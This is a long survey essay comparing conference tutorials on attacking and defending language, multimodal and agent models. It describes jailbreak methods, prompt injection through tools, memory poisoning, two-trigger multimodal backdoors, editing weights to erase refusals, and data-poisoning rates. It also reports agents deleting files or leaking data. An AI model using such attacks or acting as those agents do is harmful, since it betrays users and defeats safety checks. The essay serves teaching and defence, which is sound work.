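A model that has learned only which requests to refuse has no basis for handling an unusual one. In deliberative alignment, developers train the model to reason through a written safety policy before it answers. This should help with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito, because the model can reason about the person's intent.

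The presenters spend more time on classifiers that reason. NVIDIA researchers had a large model, DeepSeek-R1, write explanations for the correct labels in two safety datasets. They then trained two much smaller models to produce both the explanation and the label. At first, DeepSeek-R1's explanations often referred to the "ground truth" labels it had been given. The small models learned to refer to such labels even when there were none, and their output became indecisive, so the researchers had to filter the data several times.

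For a second round of training, they ran the small model four times on each example and kept those it got right two or three times. They discarded examples it always got wrong, treating them as probable labelling errors. This is sensible with noisy data, but it may also remove the hardest correctly labelled examples.

The reasoning classifiers did better than ordinary ones on safety benchmarks, especially on adversarial prompts, and scored 3 to 4 percent better on custom policies. Longer reasoning didn't help further, so a developer can limit the reasoning to a few sentences and avoid most of the delay.

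Training can also include an opponent. In Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender and reasons privately in each role. If x is an attack, y the reply and r(x, y) a score for how safely the defender responded, the two roles solve

min over attacker, max over defender: average of r(x, y)

The *Agent Safety* slides report that this produced more varied attacks than training an attacker against a fixed defender. The defender became substantially more robust with little increase in over-refusal. OpenAI's GPT-Red later used the same basic idea.

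### Why a safe model can make an unsafe agent

The tentative schedule on the ACL 2025 web page for the tutorial has no part on agents, but the presenters published a long set of slides about them. *Agent Safety* discusses why an agent built on a safe language model may still be unsafe, and sorts the additional risks by where they arise.

| Source of risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Memory and reasoning | False or poisoned memories, wrong goals that persist, reasoning that an attacker can manipulate |
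| Tools | Prompt injection, wrong use of a tool, leaked passwords or data, unauthorized changes |
| People | Too much trust in the agent, deception, loss of privacy |
| Other agents | Misunderstandings, poor coordination, behavior that no single agent would show |

The presenters left robots out because the tutorial didn't cover them.

Safety training mostly teaches a model to recognize harmful requests, but many of these failures involve no harmful request. Suppose a user asks an agent to free space on a computer, and it deletes the only copy of a thesis. The request was innocent and the command valid, and a content filter would flag neither. The slides give similar examples of agents that delete code, lose money or reveal confidential information. They also report that both malicious and ordinary users can trigger unsafe behavior in agents with tools.

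Memory makes errors last longer. If a chatbot misreads a document, the mistake usually ends with the conversation, but an agent that saves the mistake may act on it a week later, when the user has no reason to connect the two events. An attacker who can write to that memory can also influence the agent's later actions, much as a backdoor would, but without touching the training data.

Several agents working together can pass on each other's errors, but the presenters also see uses for them in defense. One agent can check another's work, or two can argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Checking works only if the two agents don't share the same blind spots, which the WildGuard results suggest is hard to arrange when both learned from similar data.

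Developers can't safely test an agent on real bank accounts, so researchers build simulated environments. ToolEmu uses a language model to imitate the agent's tools, so testers can try rare and dangerous situations without programming each one. However, a simulated bank may accept a command that a real bank would reject, or reject one that a real bank would accept, so a failure in the simulation still needs checking against the real software. The slides list reliable assessment and systematic defense of agents among the open problems.

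## Late 2025 and 2026: more languages, more modalities, wider safety

The tutorials up to mid-2025 drew most of their evidence from attacks in English. *Beyond Guardrails* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2025) was a half-day tutorial on safety in many languages and with several kinds of input. It took place in December 2025 at IJCNLP-AACL, an Asia-Pacific NLP conference in Mumbai. Somnath Banerjee works at Cisco, Rima Hazra at Eindhoven University of Technology and Animesh Mukherjee at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur, where Banerjee and Hazra did their doctoral research.

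By "guardrails" they mean conventional filters and lists of things to refuse. They argue that these can't keep up with people who mix languages, hide words in pictures or give models tools, and that developers should also change how the model works internally. The title slightly exaggerates the break from earlier tutorials, since the ACL 2025 tutorial on guardrails also taught steering and had slides on multilingual safety.

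The first half of the class covers how safety fails. Some failures need only a well-chosen prompt. For example, a model may refuse a question but agree to summarize a text that answers it. With more access, an attacker can interfere with how the model picks its next word, or edit its weights to quietly erase safety training or to add an ability in a single language. The class then presents case studies of defenses, first for one language and then for several languages and for images. It ends with evaluation and open problems.

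Five of the seven case studies are the presenters' own papers. Banerjee and colleagues also used the tutorial's website to invite other researchers to submit accepted papers, and promised to cover those that passed their review.

### Safety outside English

A model learns many languages in pretraining, but most of its safety examples may be in English. This is a case of mismatched generalization, the explanation for jailbreaks taught at ACL 2024. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed recent studies of safety beyond English and warned that safety mechanisms may not carry over well to other languages. The resulting gaps affect how reliably models detect toxic text, limit bias and prevent harm.

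The gap is hard to measure. Presenters at ACL (2025) pointed out that a test translated from English also measures the quality of the translation. This problem affects Gaikwad's small experiment, in which a model that was safe in English gave some unsafe replies in five other languages. A bad translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, which makes the model look safer than it is. A model may also look safe in a language it handles poorly, because it can't write a useful answer to anything.

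The ACL presenters cite research by Ahia and colleagues showing that models split non-English text, especially in non-Latin scripts, into too many tokens, so users pay more for worse results. The extra tokens should also increase the computation some defenses need. For example, erase-and-check would need 61 checks instead of 21 if a script takes three times as many tokens as English for the same text.

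Banerjee and colleagues pay particular attention to code-mixing, which means using two languages in one sentence, as many people in India do with Hindi and English. Code-mixing is hard for safety training to cover because the training data can include examples in both languages but few that combine them. Unlike most jailbreaks, it is also something millions of people do with no wish to deceive, so a filter that treated mixed language as suspicious would mostly block ordinary users.

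### Steering one language at a time

Three of the case studies correct a model by doing arithmetic on its weights or activations. The basic method for weights, task arithmetic, treats them as one long list of numbers. In one common version, a developer starts with weights θ, trains a copy on harmful examples to get θ_harm, and subtracts:

v = θ_harm − θ

The difference v is a rough record of what the harmful training changed. The developer then moves the original model the opposite way:

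θ_safe = θ − λ · v

The number λ sets the size of the step. A small step may leave the harmful behavior in place, while a large one can damage abilities unrelated to safety, because the harmful training will also have changed some of the weights those abilities depend on.

Soteria, the first multilingual case study, steers what its title calls "language-specific functional" parameters. Mukherjee describes what is almost certainly the same study in *Safety Alignment of LLMs*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI. The method builds on earlier research on function vectors, the compact signals that a few attention heads carry for the task a model is doing, such as naming a word's opposite. Adding such a signal to the model's activations can make it do that task. Mukherjee's group uses vectors specific to each language to steer the model toward safety. Attack success fell from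 about 60 percent to about 10 percent across several languages.

This large improvement suggests that developers can close at least part of the gap without collecting a full set of safety examples in every language. But a summary figure for several languages can hide a bad result in one of them. The drop in attack success also doesn't measure how often the steered model refuses harmless requests, which Banerjee and colleagues call "overkill" and list among the things to measure.

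A defense that treats each language separately needs some rule for code-mixed text, such as a sentence that is half Hindi and half English, and an attacker who knows about the defense could write such sentences on purpose. Also, only whoever runs the model can change its weights.

Countries that share a language may have very different ideas of what is offensive. In the same talk, Mukherjee reports that several models produced a lot of harmful content when his group tested them across about 11 cultures. To reduce it, the group used preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers.

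### Open problems from Mumbai

Banerjee and colleagues list pluralistic alignment as an open problem. A single worldwide policy will either block too much or hurt particular groups, so a model should choose the right norms for its context. The presenters at ACL 2025 similarly argued for letting each company set its own policy. When a model chooses norms automatically, an attacker can pretend to be in whichever setting permits the request, because users supply most of the context. A policy written by the company that deploys the model is harder to fake.

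A harmful request can also be disguised as arithmetic. Someone might ask only for sums and unit conversions that together amount to a plan for obtaining a restricted material. Each message is harmless, so the proposed safeguard tracks restricted items and running totals over the whole conversation. Banerjee and colleagues go further and recommend refusing whenever a restricted item appears anywhere in the chain. That would stop some attacks, but a farmer who once mentioned a regulated fertilizer might then be refused help with a planting schedule, so a limit on totals seems better.

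Their third concern is that ordinary requests can lead to dangerous actions once a model has tools. The ACL 2025 presenters had the same concern about agents.

### Failures where inputs meet

Two months before the Mumbai class, Li, Li and Ye (2025), in *ICCV 2025 Tutorial*, taught a half-day class on the safety of models that combine text, images, audio and video. ICCV is a leading computer vision conference. The class began, much as the field did, with small changes to images. According to the presenters' proposal, *Towards Safe Multi-Modal Learning*, the first technical part covers attacks on one kind of input at a time. For example, changes to a picture can make a model answer questions about it wrongly, and a text prompt can jailbreak the model.

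The next part covers the often poor match between an image's vectors and those of the text about it. When the match is poor, the model may rely on what it learned from text over what the image shows, especially about where objects are, or describe objects that aren't there. Li and colleagues teach these hallucinations together with attacks that worsen the mismatch. An attacker can make the model produce nonsense by changing an image so that its vectors no longer fit the text.

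The last group of threats exists only because the inputs are combined. One example is a backdoor with one trigger in the image and another in the question, which makes the model misbehave only when both are present. If a random test has a one in a thousand chance of including each trigger, a backdoor with a single trigger would appear in about one in a thousand tests, and one with two triggers in about one in a million. Checking images and questions separately would also miss the backdoor, since neither trigger does anything alone.

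In another example, the attacker plants a backdoor through an image and triggers it with text. Images work well for planting it because an attacker can adjust pixel values gradually, and a short phrase is an easy trigger to supply. In the study Li and colleagues cite, the attacker plants the backdoor while the model is in use, as with the training-free backdoors listed at NAACL 2024.

The ACL 2024 tutorial had already shown that images can defeat text-based safety training. The ICCV tutorial added a way to sort such failures by how much they depend on combining modalities, so defenders know where to look. It offered less on how to fix them. Li and colleagues ended with the limits of existing defenses, which take too much computation, generalize poorly to new attacks and are hard to explain.

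Li, Li and Ye (2026) corrected more of this in a second version, *CVPR 2026 Tutorial*, presented at CVPR in June 2026. They added a long part on defenses, including safety fine-tuning, preference training and methods that need no training. Another new part covered safety assumptions that fail once a model takes several kinds of input. For example, the two-trigger backdoor defeats the assumption that a system is safe if each input passes its own check.

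Video also seems to weaken models' safety. *From Evaluation to Defense* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built from 11,400 pairs of videos and questions in 19 categories of risk. Adding video lowered the models' safety performance by an average of 34.2 percent. As developers add new kinds of input, each one apparently needs its own safety work.

### Jailbreaks beside hallucinations

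Other tutorials from this period cover attacks alongside other weaknesses of language models. The outline of *Towards Robust and Trustworthy Large Language Models*, a 2025 tutorial at the Asian Conference on Machine Learning (ACML), starts with jailbreaks and cites the GCG and PAIR papers. It then moves to problems that involve no attacker. One is prompt sensitivity, where a model performs differently on two prompts that mean the same thing. Another is position bias, where a model favors information because of its position, for example by preferring the first of two answers it is comparing. The outline then covers hallucinations, social bias, reasoning models and multimodal models.

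The ACML presenters define robustness problems as inconsistent behavior under equivalent conditions. This fits a jailbreak that adds a meaningless suffix to a request, since the model's answer changes even though the request hasn't. It fits a fictional scenario less well, because a model might reasonably treat a story about a crime differently from a request for help with one. The definition also leaves out models that fail consistently, so an unsafe chatbot that helps with a dangerous request however the user phrases it would count as perfectly robust.

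Teaching the subjects together has a practical benefit, because researchers often use language models as judges, and a fault such as position bias can distort a comparison of two defended systems. Someone who knows about the bias can swap the order of the answers and check whether the verdict changes.

*Tutorial on Responsible Vision-Language Generative Models* (Kim, Du and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICCV, combined topics in a similar way. It gives equal time to unlearning, adversarial attacks and the theory of robustness, and introduces all three as reliability challenges. It also describes jailbreaking as an arms race, a description that fits ordinary reliability problems poorly because bugs don't adapt to repairs.

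The most explicit attempt to address hallucinations and adversarial attacks together was *From Hallucination Detection to Adversarial Defense*, presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in September 2026. Franchi (2026) promised "a unified framework" for the safety of language and vision-language models. There is some basis for this, since on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, methods for reducing hallucinations can also lower the success rate of jailbreaks, and jailbreak defenses can reduce hallucinations.

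However, a detector for one fault won't necessarily catch the other. A common way to find hallucinations is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers disagree. A jailbroken model may give the same accurate, dangerous answer every time, so this test would not flag it.

### Removing what a model knows

At ACL in July 2026, Zheyuan Liu, Yixin Wan and seven colleagues taught a tutorial on what they call knowledge control. In their abstract in the *Proceedings of the 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026), they describe it as changing or removing selected behaviors after training without retraining the whole model. One of the presenters, Kai-Wei Chang, had helped teach the 2021 EMNLP tutorial on adversarial examples.

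The tutorial covers three methods: unlearning, knowledge editing and inference-time interventions. A tutorial at ACL 2024 had already covered an early version of unlearning that had serious side effects. Knowledge editing changes particular facts, such as the name of a company's chief executive. Inference-time interventions adjust the model's behavior as it runs, without changing its weights. The examples, which cover both text and images, include protecting privacy, reducing bias and correcting errors.

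Removing knowledge from a model is appealing for security because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model no longer has. Other defenses can leave the ability in place, as the attacks on circuit breakers showed. Removal would be stronger if it worked completely, but it is hard to separate what should go from what should stay. Deleting one person's home address should do little damage elsewhere, while deleting knowledge of a poison may also delete what a doctor needs to treat poisoning. The presenters therefore teach evaluation as a balance between forgetting, retention and fairness.

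That list doesn't mention an attacker, and the unlearning results taught at ACL 2024 left jailbreaks out too.

Liu and colleagues teach editing as a way to make models more responsible, but Banerjee and colleagues list it among the ways safety fails, because the same tools let someone erase refusals or plant a backdoor. Both uses require access to the weights, which everyone has if the model can be downloaded publicly.

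### Is attack and defense still a subject of its own?

The conference programs suggest that attacking and defending large language models is becoming less of a separate tutorial topic. The table uses conferences' published lists, including ACL's *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing Tutorial Abstracts* (2025) and *Proceedings of the 19th Conference of the European Chapter of the Association* (2026).

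| Conference | Tutorials | Closest to attack and defense |
|---|---|---|
| EMNLP, November 2025 | 7 | None |
| EACL, March 2026 | 4 | None |
| ACL, July 2026 | 6 | Knowledge control |
| ICML, July 2026 | 10 | Unlearning data at scale |
| IJCAI-ECAI, August 2026 | 27 | Safety and security of language models, agents and robots |
| ECCV, September 2026 | 9 | Hallucination detection and adversarial defense |

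Only two of these 63 tutorials have security or adversarial defense in their titles. The one devoted to security was at IJCAI, a general AI conference. IJCAI (2026) describes it as an overview, based on real cases, of how to find and reduce weaknesses in language models, agents and robots. Its presenter, Mark Maybury, works at the defense company Lockheed Martin.

ICML shows the change most clearly. It had hosted a whole tutorial on jailbreaks, but a year later its call for proposals (ICML, 2026) put safety in a single category with unlearning, watermarking and fingerprinting. The winning proposal closest to that category was about unlearning. At NeurIPS, *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) was broader still, covering human values, the views of different groups, oversight and extreme risks.

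These programs are weaker evidence than they look, because conferences avoid repeating recent topics. NeurIPS's *Call for Tutorials 2026* (2026) discourages topics that overlap substantially with tutorials from the past two years at NeurIPS, ICML or closely related conferences. The ICML jailbreak tutorial of July 2025 falls within that period, so a similar proposal would have started at a disadvantage however important the subject was. The programs are also so small that one different choice would have changed the mix of topics. Vernade and White (2026), in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Tutorials*, report that they chose seven of 52 proposals and invited three more presenters.

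Under the same call, a tutorial should not focus narrowly on its presenters' own results or tools. Several of the tutorials on attacks and defenses, including the one in Mumbai, would have had to change to meet that standard.

The subject remains active outside the tutorial schedule. ICML had a session of talks on safety and jailbreaks in July 2026. One paper there presented Jailbreak Foundry, a system of several AI agents that turns published jailbreak papers into programs researchers can run under the same conditions. It was built because new attacks appear faster than benchmarks can add them.

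Agent safety and security in particular have moved into workshops, where researchers present unfinished work to each other. In *Agents in the Wild*, Song, Wang and colleagues called their ICLR workshop the first venue dedicated to the safety and security of agents in real use, and ICML (2026) accepted a workshop on the same theme. *The 6th Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision* (Liu and Wang, 2026), held at CVPR, focused on the safety of vision-language agents. Workshops suit a field whose results are still changing, while NeurIPS wants tutorials on a "sufficiently mature area". Agent security may be too new for many tutorials, although the hands-on class at FLAIRS 2026 covered part of it.

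Reliability hasn't absorbed everything on its own side either. LREC's *Hallucination in Large Foundation Models* (2026) covers hallucination alone.

Whether the subjects should merge depends on what a test is for. Let F(x) be 1 if the model fails on input x and 0 otherwise. A reliability test estimates how often ordinary users meet a failure, and a security test asks whether an attacker can find one:

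reliability: average of F(x) over the inputs people normally send

security: max of F(x) over the inputs an attacker could send

Suppose a model fails on one in a thousand phrasings of a request, and a fix removes 99 percent of those failures. Ordinary users will now see one failure in 100,000 attempts, and most companies would consider the problem solved. But an attacker guessing at random would need about 100,000 attempts instead of 1,000, which is still fewer than GCG makes by default for one suffix, and an attacker with a good search method doesn't have to guess at random.

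So it makes sense to teach causes together, as Li and colleagues do with mismatched images and text, but a combined "trustworthiness" score would hide the result that matters to a defender. A shared defense is most useful for agents. An assistant without permission to delete files can't delete someone's thesis, whether it is following a command in a stranger's email or has misunderstood its instructions.

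## How the tutorials divide their time

Most presenters published a schedule or outline with the length of each part, so readers can compare what they emphasized. The table covers five tutorials from earlier sections and one new one, *Safety Issues for Generative AI*, held in January 2025 at COLING, another NLP conference. Times are in minutes and exclude breaks.

| Tutorial | Total | Attacks and failures | Defenses | Mixed | Other |
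|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAACL, June 2024 | 190 | 0 | 0 | 140 | 50 |
| ACL, August 2024 | 180 | 75 | 0 | 40 | 65 |
| COLING, January 2025 | 150 | 30 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| ACL, July 2025 | 180 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 15 |
| ICCV, October 2025 | 190 | 135 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| IJCNLP-AACL, December 2025 | 160 | 25 | 75 | 0 | 60 |

The table sorts each part of a tutorial by its heading, or by its description where the heading could fit either attacks or defenses. A part that covers defenses together with attacks or their causes counts as mixed, and all its minutes go in that column because no schedule divides the time within a part. "Other" includes introductions, background, evaluation, questions and future research. At COLING it also includes half an hour on deception, persuasion and whether models might be conscious.

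Presenters may therefore have covered a subject even where its count is zero. Chen and colleagues taught many defenses at NAACL, but always in the same part as the threats. Headings can also be slightly misleading. At ICCV, Li and colleagues planned to cover some jailbreak defenses in a part named for exploitation. The "alignment attacks" part at ACL 2025 included the instruction hierarchy, a defense that trains a model to put the developer's instructions above the user's.

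Chen and colleagues spent most of their tutorial on four topics, with 35 minutes each for training-time threats, test-time threats, privacy and copyright. Jailbreaks and prompt injection shared the test-time part, which was 18 percent of the tutorial. At the ACL tutorial two months later, attacks took 42 percent of the time, with 35 minutes on text, 25 on images and other inputs, and 15 on additional attacks. Causes and defenses shared 40 minutes. Al Mamun's slides explain four defenses in some detail, which leaves less than ten minutes for each on average after the time for causes.

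The ACL 2025 tutorial spent 55 minutes on attacks and security testing, 55 on guardrails and steering, and 55 on a mix of attacks, guardrails and steering. Guardrails and steering therefore took between 31 and 61 percent of the tutorial, depending on how the mixed 55 minutes were split.

The presenters' own research probably explains these figures better than the date does. NVIDIA builds guardrails, and the Mumbai group develops methods for steering models. The December 2025 class in Mumbai fits a shift from attacks to defenses as the field matured, but the ICCV class, held only two months earlier, spent the largest share of its time on attacks and failures, at 71 percent. Researchers had spent less time studying attacks that combine images and text, so there were fewer defenses to teach.

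### Schedules and the actual classes

Several of the published schedules contain signs that the tutorial as taught may have differed. The NAACL schedule totals 190 minutes, but a slot of three and a half hours with the usual half-hour break would leave only 180. The ACL (2024) timetable still gives the date as "TBD" and lists Nael Abu-Ghazaleh as teaching causes and defenses, although the slides on defenses are Al Mamun's.

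The ACL 2025 presenters marked their schedule as tentative and dated it Sunday, July 7, but ACL's *Tutorials* (2025) gives the correct date, July 27. The schedule also leaves no time for their long set of slides on agents, so they either cut something else or never taught that material. In Mumbai, Banerjee and colleagues planned two 80-minute sessions, but the listed items add up to 75 and 85 minutes, so differences of five or ten minutes between tutorials are not worth interpreting.

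### One objective or many categories

The time spent on a subject doesn't show how the presenters connected it to the rest of the tutorial. In their 2018 tutorial, Mądry and Kolter derived both attack and defense from one objective, in which an attacker chooses the image change δ to raise the loss L and a defender chooses the model's parameters θ to keep it low.

*From adversarial examples to training robust models*, the chapter on defense in their online notes, works out how to train such a model. Each training step needs the gradient of a maximum, which looks hard to compute. A result called Danskin's theorem makes it simple:

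∇θ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

Here δ* is the permitted change that makes the loss largest. The equation means that the defender can find the worst attack on an image, hold it fixed, and then train on the attacked image in the usual way. Training on attacked images therefore follows from the objective as well as from common sense. The theorem also gives a reason to train against strong attacks, since it holds only if δ* is the true maximum. Nobody can be sure of finding that maximum for a large network, so the notes rely on experience, which shows that training works better when the attack is better.

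The notes get a second kind of defense from the same argument. The attacks that people find give a lower limit on the worst possible loss, and convex relaxation gives an upper limit:

loss under the best attack found ≤ worst possible loss ≤ relaxed bound

A defender can train the model to reduce the left side, which makes it resist the attacks people can find, or the right side, which gives it resistance they can prove. In principle, the defender could also compute the middle exactly, but this would require solving a very slow optimization problem for every image on every pass through the data. Each way of studying the attack therefore leads to a way of training the defense, and students can see why one of the three is impractical.

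Presenters of the language-model tutorials mostly classify the existing literature. Fu and colleagues write in their abstract that the ACL 2024 tutorial "categorizes existing research" by learning architecture and attack method. Chen and colleagues organized theirs mainly by stages in a model's life cycle, and Li and colleagues by how an attack uses the combination of inputs.

The slides for *LLM Security* divide automated jailbreaks into three families. Optimization methods search for a prompt that works better. Side-channel methods put the request into another form, such as a cipher, a rare language or a picture. Distribution-based methods build on the ways people write jailbreaks, such as role-play and persuasion. The slides describe their list of papers as "just a snapshot".

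Such categories help newcomers navigate the field, but they can separate attacks that work alike. *LLM Security* lists GCG under optimization and Qi and colleagues' image attack under side channels, alongside ciphers and rare languages. The two attacks have almost the same objective, so grouping attacks by objective would put them together.

The defenses in these tutorials don't follow from the attacker's objective either. Perplexity filtering came from noticing that the strings GCG produces are gibberish, and erase-and-check came from wanting a guarantee against added text. Both are reasonable, but a student who understood every attack still couldn't derive them.

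### Does ICML 2025 break the pattern?

The ICML 2025 tutorial on jailbreaking is the most likely exception. In their abstract on ICML's website, Hassani, Karbasi and Robey promise "mathematical foundations" and a unified perspective, but also a comprehensive overview of recent advances, as a survey would. The abstract doesn't include timings for each part, so we can't tell how long they spent on the mathematics.

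Robey's 2024 lecture at Pennsylvania gives some idea of how one of the presenters combines the two approaches. For attacks, the lecture uses a single definition of a jailbreak, which is close to the 2018 approach. But SmoothLLM, the group's main defense, came from an observation about GCG's suffixes, not from that definition. If the ICML tutorial was similar, it was a survey that began more mathematically than the others.

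The 2018 tutorial also included more than a derivation. In the abstract on NeurIPS's website, Mądry and Kolter promise to "survey some of the key challenges" before turning to adversarial examples. Their opening slides include three "commandments": don't train on data you don't fully trust, don't let anyone you don't fully trust use your model or see its outputs, and don't fully trust its predictions. The first two are about poisoning and model theft, which the central formula doesn't cover.

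Other tutorials on images were also surveys. *Our tutorial on Practical Adversarial Robustness at CVPR*, by Pin-Yu Chen's co-presenter, describes the class as partly a survey of attack types. The contrast is therefore clearest between the language-model tutorials and one unusually unified class, and it doesn't apply to all tutorials on images.

### Prerequisites and exercises

The language-model tutorials require little preparation. Chen and colleagues assumed no specific background but recommended knowing the basics of deep learning and language models. Li and colleagues expected a foundation in machine learning and computer vision but did not require experience with models that take more than one type of input. Banerjee and colleagues expected more, including knowledge of fine-tuning and of transformers, the standard design for language models. They described Python as helpful and did not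 require experience in AI safety. The red-teaming tutorial at NAACL 2025 had no prerequisites.

Low prerequisites suit a survey because readers can understand what a perplexity filter does without being able to build one. The 2018 notes are harder to follow without calculus and some programming, but readers can check the argument themselves. The chapter on defense is a downloadable notebook in which readers train two small networks to recognize handwritten digits. When an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary network's error rate rises from about 1 percent to 71 percent. The adversarially trained network has an error rate of 2.8 percent under the same attack.

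The notes then warn against trusting this result too quickly, since a network easily learns to resist the particular attack it trained on. Readers try a one-step attack, a longer one and one with random starting points, and the error rate stays between 2.6 and 2.9 percent. The notes add that the network may still fail against changes measured by a different norm. The exercise gives readers practice in testing a defense with new attacks, while slides can only recommend doing so.

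Among the language-model tutorials, the two on red-teaming gave the most time to practice. Nagireddy and colleagues set aside 60 of their 180 minutes for it at NAACL 2025. The ICML presenters promised to go through Python programs, and Banerjee and colleagues planned short demonstrations, small hands-on evaluations and a red-teaming checklist to take home. The materials for most of the others are mainly slides and references. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024) posted a handout for every part, and Fu and colleagues posted slides, a reading list and a link for live questions.

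*Introducing the XLab AI Security Guide* says that students had no high-quality coding exercises for understanding GCG, even though the research had thousands of citations. The paper presents a set of coding notebooks meant to fill this gap. Its writers believe that people learn more by rebuilding a paper's method in code.

Exercises call for some caution because a working jailbreak may help someone who wants the forbidden answer, whereas a program that makes a network misread a digit harms nobody. Banerjee and colleagues limited their demonstrations to sanitized prompts and examples that nobody could act on. Tutorials can still include useful exercises under these limits, such as attacking a small model trained to refuse some harmless topic.

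### Who teaches, and whose work they teach

Some presenters of these tutorials held industry jobs from the start. Kolter was a professor at Carnegie Mellon and chief scientist of the Bosch AI center, and Mądry was at MIT (Packt Hub, 2018). All seven presenters at NAACL 2024 were students or had university posts, and two also worked at NVIDIA. The ACL 2024 presenters all came from one university. One of them, Abu-Ghazaleh, was a specialist in computer systems security whose group had found attacks on processors that led manufacturers to change their products.

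By 2025, company researchers were much more prominent. They made up most of the group at ACL, two of the three presenters at the NAACL red-teaming class and one of the three in Mumbai. All three ICML presenters had both university and company affiliations. Company researchers brought experience with products that people use, which academics often lack. But a company that sells guardrails has an interest in persuading developers that they need them, and the ACL 2025 schedule included a lot of time on guardrails.

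Estimates of how much presenters taught their own work are rough because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues give a figure of at least 60 percent for other researchers' work, which leaves up to 40 percent for their own. Presenters wrote or co-wrote five of the ten references in the ICCV proposal. In Mumbai, the presenters' own five case studies took about 53 of the 160 minutes, a third of the class, if the papers in each part got equal time.

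The 2018 tutorial also relied heavily on its presenters' research. Mądry co-authored the paper that the central formula came from, and helped prove both theorems about the drawbacks of robustness. This reliance matters less in a derivation than in a survey, because listeners can check whether each step of a derivation follows. In a survey, the presenters decide which of many papers deserve ten minutes, and a newcomer can't tell what they left out.

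### What a survey gains and loses

There is far more research on language models than a three-hour class can cover. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports about 50,000 papers on language-model safety in the two years after ChatGPT's release, and cites a selected set of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024. If Fu and colleagues had covered all 258 in their 75 minutes on attacks, each paper would have had about 17 seconds. Someone therefore has to select and sort the papers, and newcomers benefit when experienced researchers do it.

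A survey can also include attacks that share no mathematics. A class derived entirely from GCG's objective would explain garbled suffixes well, but it would explain little about attacks that use handwritten stories, mixed languages or a malicious email. Those attacks may matter more to someone running a real service. The 2018 tutorial had a similar limitation, since Mądry and Kolter set aside the question of which changes an attacker may make.

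Surveys are also easier to keep current. Banerjee and colleagues could invite new papers through their website because adding one to a list doesn't require changing the rest. But survey material goes out of date quickly, as the list of attacks in *LLM Security* will.

The derivation in the 2018 tutorial has lasted longer, and lecturers at the University of Pennsylvania still used that tutorial more than five years later. The comparison with the NAACL 2024 tutorial isn't quite fair, because the newer tutorial is only two and a half years old and lecturers may still be using its slides in 2029. Some of its categories should also last, since attackers will presumably keep targeting both training and finished models.

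The arguments in the surveys are also staying relevant longer than the numbers. The proof behind erase-and-check still holds, but the success rates against Vicuna in the same slides are for a chatbot from 2023. Presenters with three hours could keep most of their survey and still spend one 35-minute part deriving one such proof properly.

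## Which ideas from image robustness were kept, changed or dropped

The language-model tutorials kept most of the vocabulary of image robustness but much less of its mathematics. Their published slides and outlines show which ideas got space, but they are an incomplete record, because a presenter may have explained other ideas aloud or in answer to questions.

| Idea | Research on images | Tutorials on language models |
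|---|---|---|
| Access levels | White-box and black-box | The same, with more kinds of partial access |
| Gradient-based search | Over pixel values | Over tokens, and still over pixels |
| Transfer between models | Computed noise | Computed noise and readable prompts |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Wrong labels | Unwanted text, code and actions |
| Attacker's goal | A wrong label | A forbidden reply |
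| Limit on the attacker | A small norm | Almost any text |
| Smoothing | A proof about distance | Assumptions about prompts |
| Price of robustness | Lower accuracy | Over-refusal, and some lost accuracy |
| Measure | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate, according to a judge |
| Min-max objective | Organizes the 2018 course | Rare |
| Convex-relaxation certificates | A main topic | Missing from the defense slides |
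| Why attacks work | Properties of networks and data | Gaps in safety training |

### What carried over

The tutorials classify attackers by their access to the model, almost exactly as image robustness research did. In their introduction at ACL 2024, Fu and colleagues list white-box, grey-box and black-box attackers. *Jailbreaking Presentation*, the slide deck from Stirling, sorts automated jailbreaks first by access and then by method. Its white-box attacks use gradients, output probabilities or fine-tuning, and its black-box attacks use prompts, templates or translation.

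Fine-tuning doesn't fit this scheme well, because a customer who fine-tunes a closed model changes its weights without seeing them. *Causes of Vulnerabilities in LLM*, from the ACL 2024 tutorial, covers this case in a separate part. Mądry and Kolter's 2018 slides on deployed models cover only people who send inputs and read outputs.

Gradient-based search also carried over. On a slide about white-box attacks, Shayegani describes the method in three steps: fix the desired output, backpropagate (compute the gradient by working backwards through the network), and find the optimized input. Shayegani names projected gradient descent (citing Mądry and colleagues) as the method for images, and AutoPrompt and GCG as the methods for text. *LLM Security* lists three drawbacks of GCG: it needs white-box access, it is very slow, and it produces gibberish. Projected gradient descent on images has only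 the first drawback, so gradient-based search is much less convenient for text than for images.

Goodfellow and colleagues noticed in 2014 that an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Shayegani teaches the same result for images that jailbreak vision-language models. These images transferred among three open models, but in Qi and colleagues' experiments the transferred attacks were much weaker than direct ones.

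Readable prompts also transfer between models. Robey reports in his 2024 lecture that prompts from PAIR transferred strongly to Vicuna, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini. Some of these prompts came from attacks on GPT-4, so the attacker didn't need white-box access to any target. This is less puzzling than transfer between image classifiers, because a story that jailbreaks one chatbot will plausibly work on another trained on similar text. It is harder to see why the same faint noise should cause errors in two image classifiers.

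Poisoning and backdoors were already in the 2018 slides, which cite an experiment in which a single altered training image changed the predictions for many test images. At NAACL, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave threats during training their own part of the tutorial and extended the coverage to instruction tuning and human feedback. ACL's *LLM Alignment and Misalignment* (2025), another set of slides from the guardrails tutorial, states that an attacker typically has to poison 0.2 to 3 percent of the training data for classification and much less for text generation.

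The ACL presenters also distinguish between stages of training. They say that corrupting 0.1 percent of a base model's data is infeasible, but that corrupting 0.1 percent of the data for a particular task is trivial. This is mostly because the datasets differ in size. For a base model that learns from ten trillion tokens, 0.1 percent is ten billion tokens, while for a task with 10,000 examples it is ten examples.

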